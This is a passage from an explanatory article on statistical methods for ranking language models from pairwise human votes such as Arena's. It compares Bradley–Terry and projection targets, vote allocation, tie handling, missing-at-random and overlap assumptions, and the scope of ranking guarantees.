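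That second result partly follows from how the experiment measures error. The experiment defines the true answer as the projection, and a method that assumes no cycles generally approaches a different value. The experiment shows that the restricted version estimates the projection poorly when preferences form cycles, but not that the projection is the right summary of those preferences.

The choice also affects which votes a platform should collect. Frauen and colleagues derive the best way to spend a fixed budget, favouring cheap pairs that have a large effect on the uncertainty of the scores. Under the Bradley–Terry assumption, and with all else equal, their formula assigns more votes to close contests, as Arena does. For the projection, it assigns more votes to lopsided contests because their log-odds are harder to estimate, so a pair with a 90% favourite should get 1.67 times as many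 votes as an even pair. In their simulation, the optimised allocation reduced the squared error for the Bradley–Terry target by only 4%, well within the margin of error.

#### Arena votes

Frauen and colleagues also applied their method to older Arena data, with 32,980 prompts, one comparison per prompt and 20 language models. They described each prompt by 102 numbers, mostly a compressed record of the words in it. The corrected and plug-in estimates gave similar rankings, but the plug-in intervals had almost no width. Replacing the word-based description with OpenAI's text embeddings made little difference. The results show that the method can run on real data, but they can't show whether its intervals are correct, because the true scores for these votes are unknown.

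The Bradley–Terry ranking differed more from an earlier published ranking than the Borda and rank centrality rankings did, possibly because of how ties were counted. With four possible outcomes, the default settings count "both good" as a full win for each model and "both bad" as a win for neither. For each pair, the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the log-odds of the lower-numbered model. If two equal models each win 35% of the votes, 20% are "both good" and 10% are "both bad", the lower-numbered model gets a win probability of 55% and a false lead of 35 points on Arena's scale. If the Arena analysis used these defaults, its Bradley–Terry scores depend partly on an arbitrary numbering. Counting every tie as half a win for each model would avoid the problem.

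### Votes that nobody cast

The corrected estimate requires overlap, meaning every pair of models must have some chance of a vote on every kind of prompt. This is a serious restriction for a leaderboard on which many pairs have no votes at all. A Bradley–Terry fit can estimate those pairs from votes on other pairs, and Zhang and colleagues' method can do the same at each prompt. Without the kind of assumption these methods make, we can't infer anything definite about A against C from votes on A against B and B against C.

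Very small selection probabilities are also a problem. If a pair of models has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a vote on a certain kind of prompt, the method multiplies the residual of each such vote by 1,000, so a few votes can dominate the estimate. Frauen and colleagues suggest limiting the weights, which stabilizes the estimate but introduces some bias.

The votes must also be missing at random, meaning that among prompts with the same features, whether someone votes can't depend on which answer they prefer. Suppose 60% of visitors prefer A's answers, but 50% of A's supporters vote and 40% of B's do. A then wins 65% of the votes. Nobody can detect this error from the votes alone, and the correction doesn't remove it. Frauen and colleagues suggest that future work could replace the single estimate with a range of values that allows for such differences in voting rates.

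### Which prompts a guarantee covers

In the earlier example, A beats B 70% of the time on code and 40% of the time on everything else. If 40% of prompts are code, A's average lead in log-odds is 0.4 × 0.85 − 0.6 × 0.41, or about 0.10. So A leads on average and on every code prompt, but not on the other prompts. A model that leads on every prompt also leads on average.

| Scope | What the guarantee covers | Method | Main requirements |
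|---|---|---|---|
| One prompt, chosen in advance | The rank of one language model, or the ranks of all of them | Avelar Menendez and colleagues | The linear formula is correct |
| Every prompt in a domain | A leads B, or A is in the top K, on all of them | Wang and colleagues | Smooth scores, few features, and prompts independent of pairing |
| Average over a domain, with the logistic curve | A's average score is higher than B's | Zhang and colleagues | Bradley–Terry holds on each prompt, the comparison graph is well connected, and the flexible fit is accurate enough |
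| Average over prompts, without the logistic curve | Simultaneous intervals for Borda or other chosen scores | Frauen and colleagues | Overlap, votes missing at random, and accurate enough fits |
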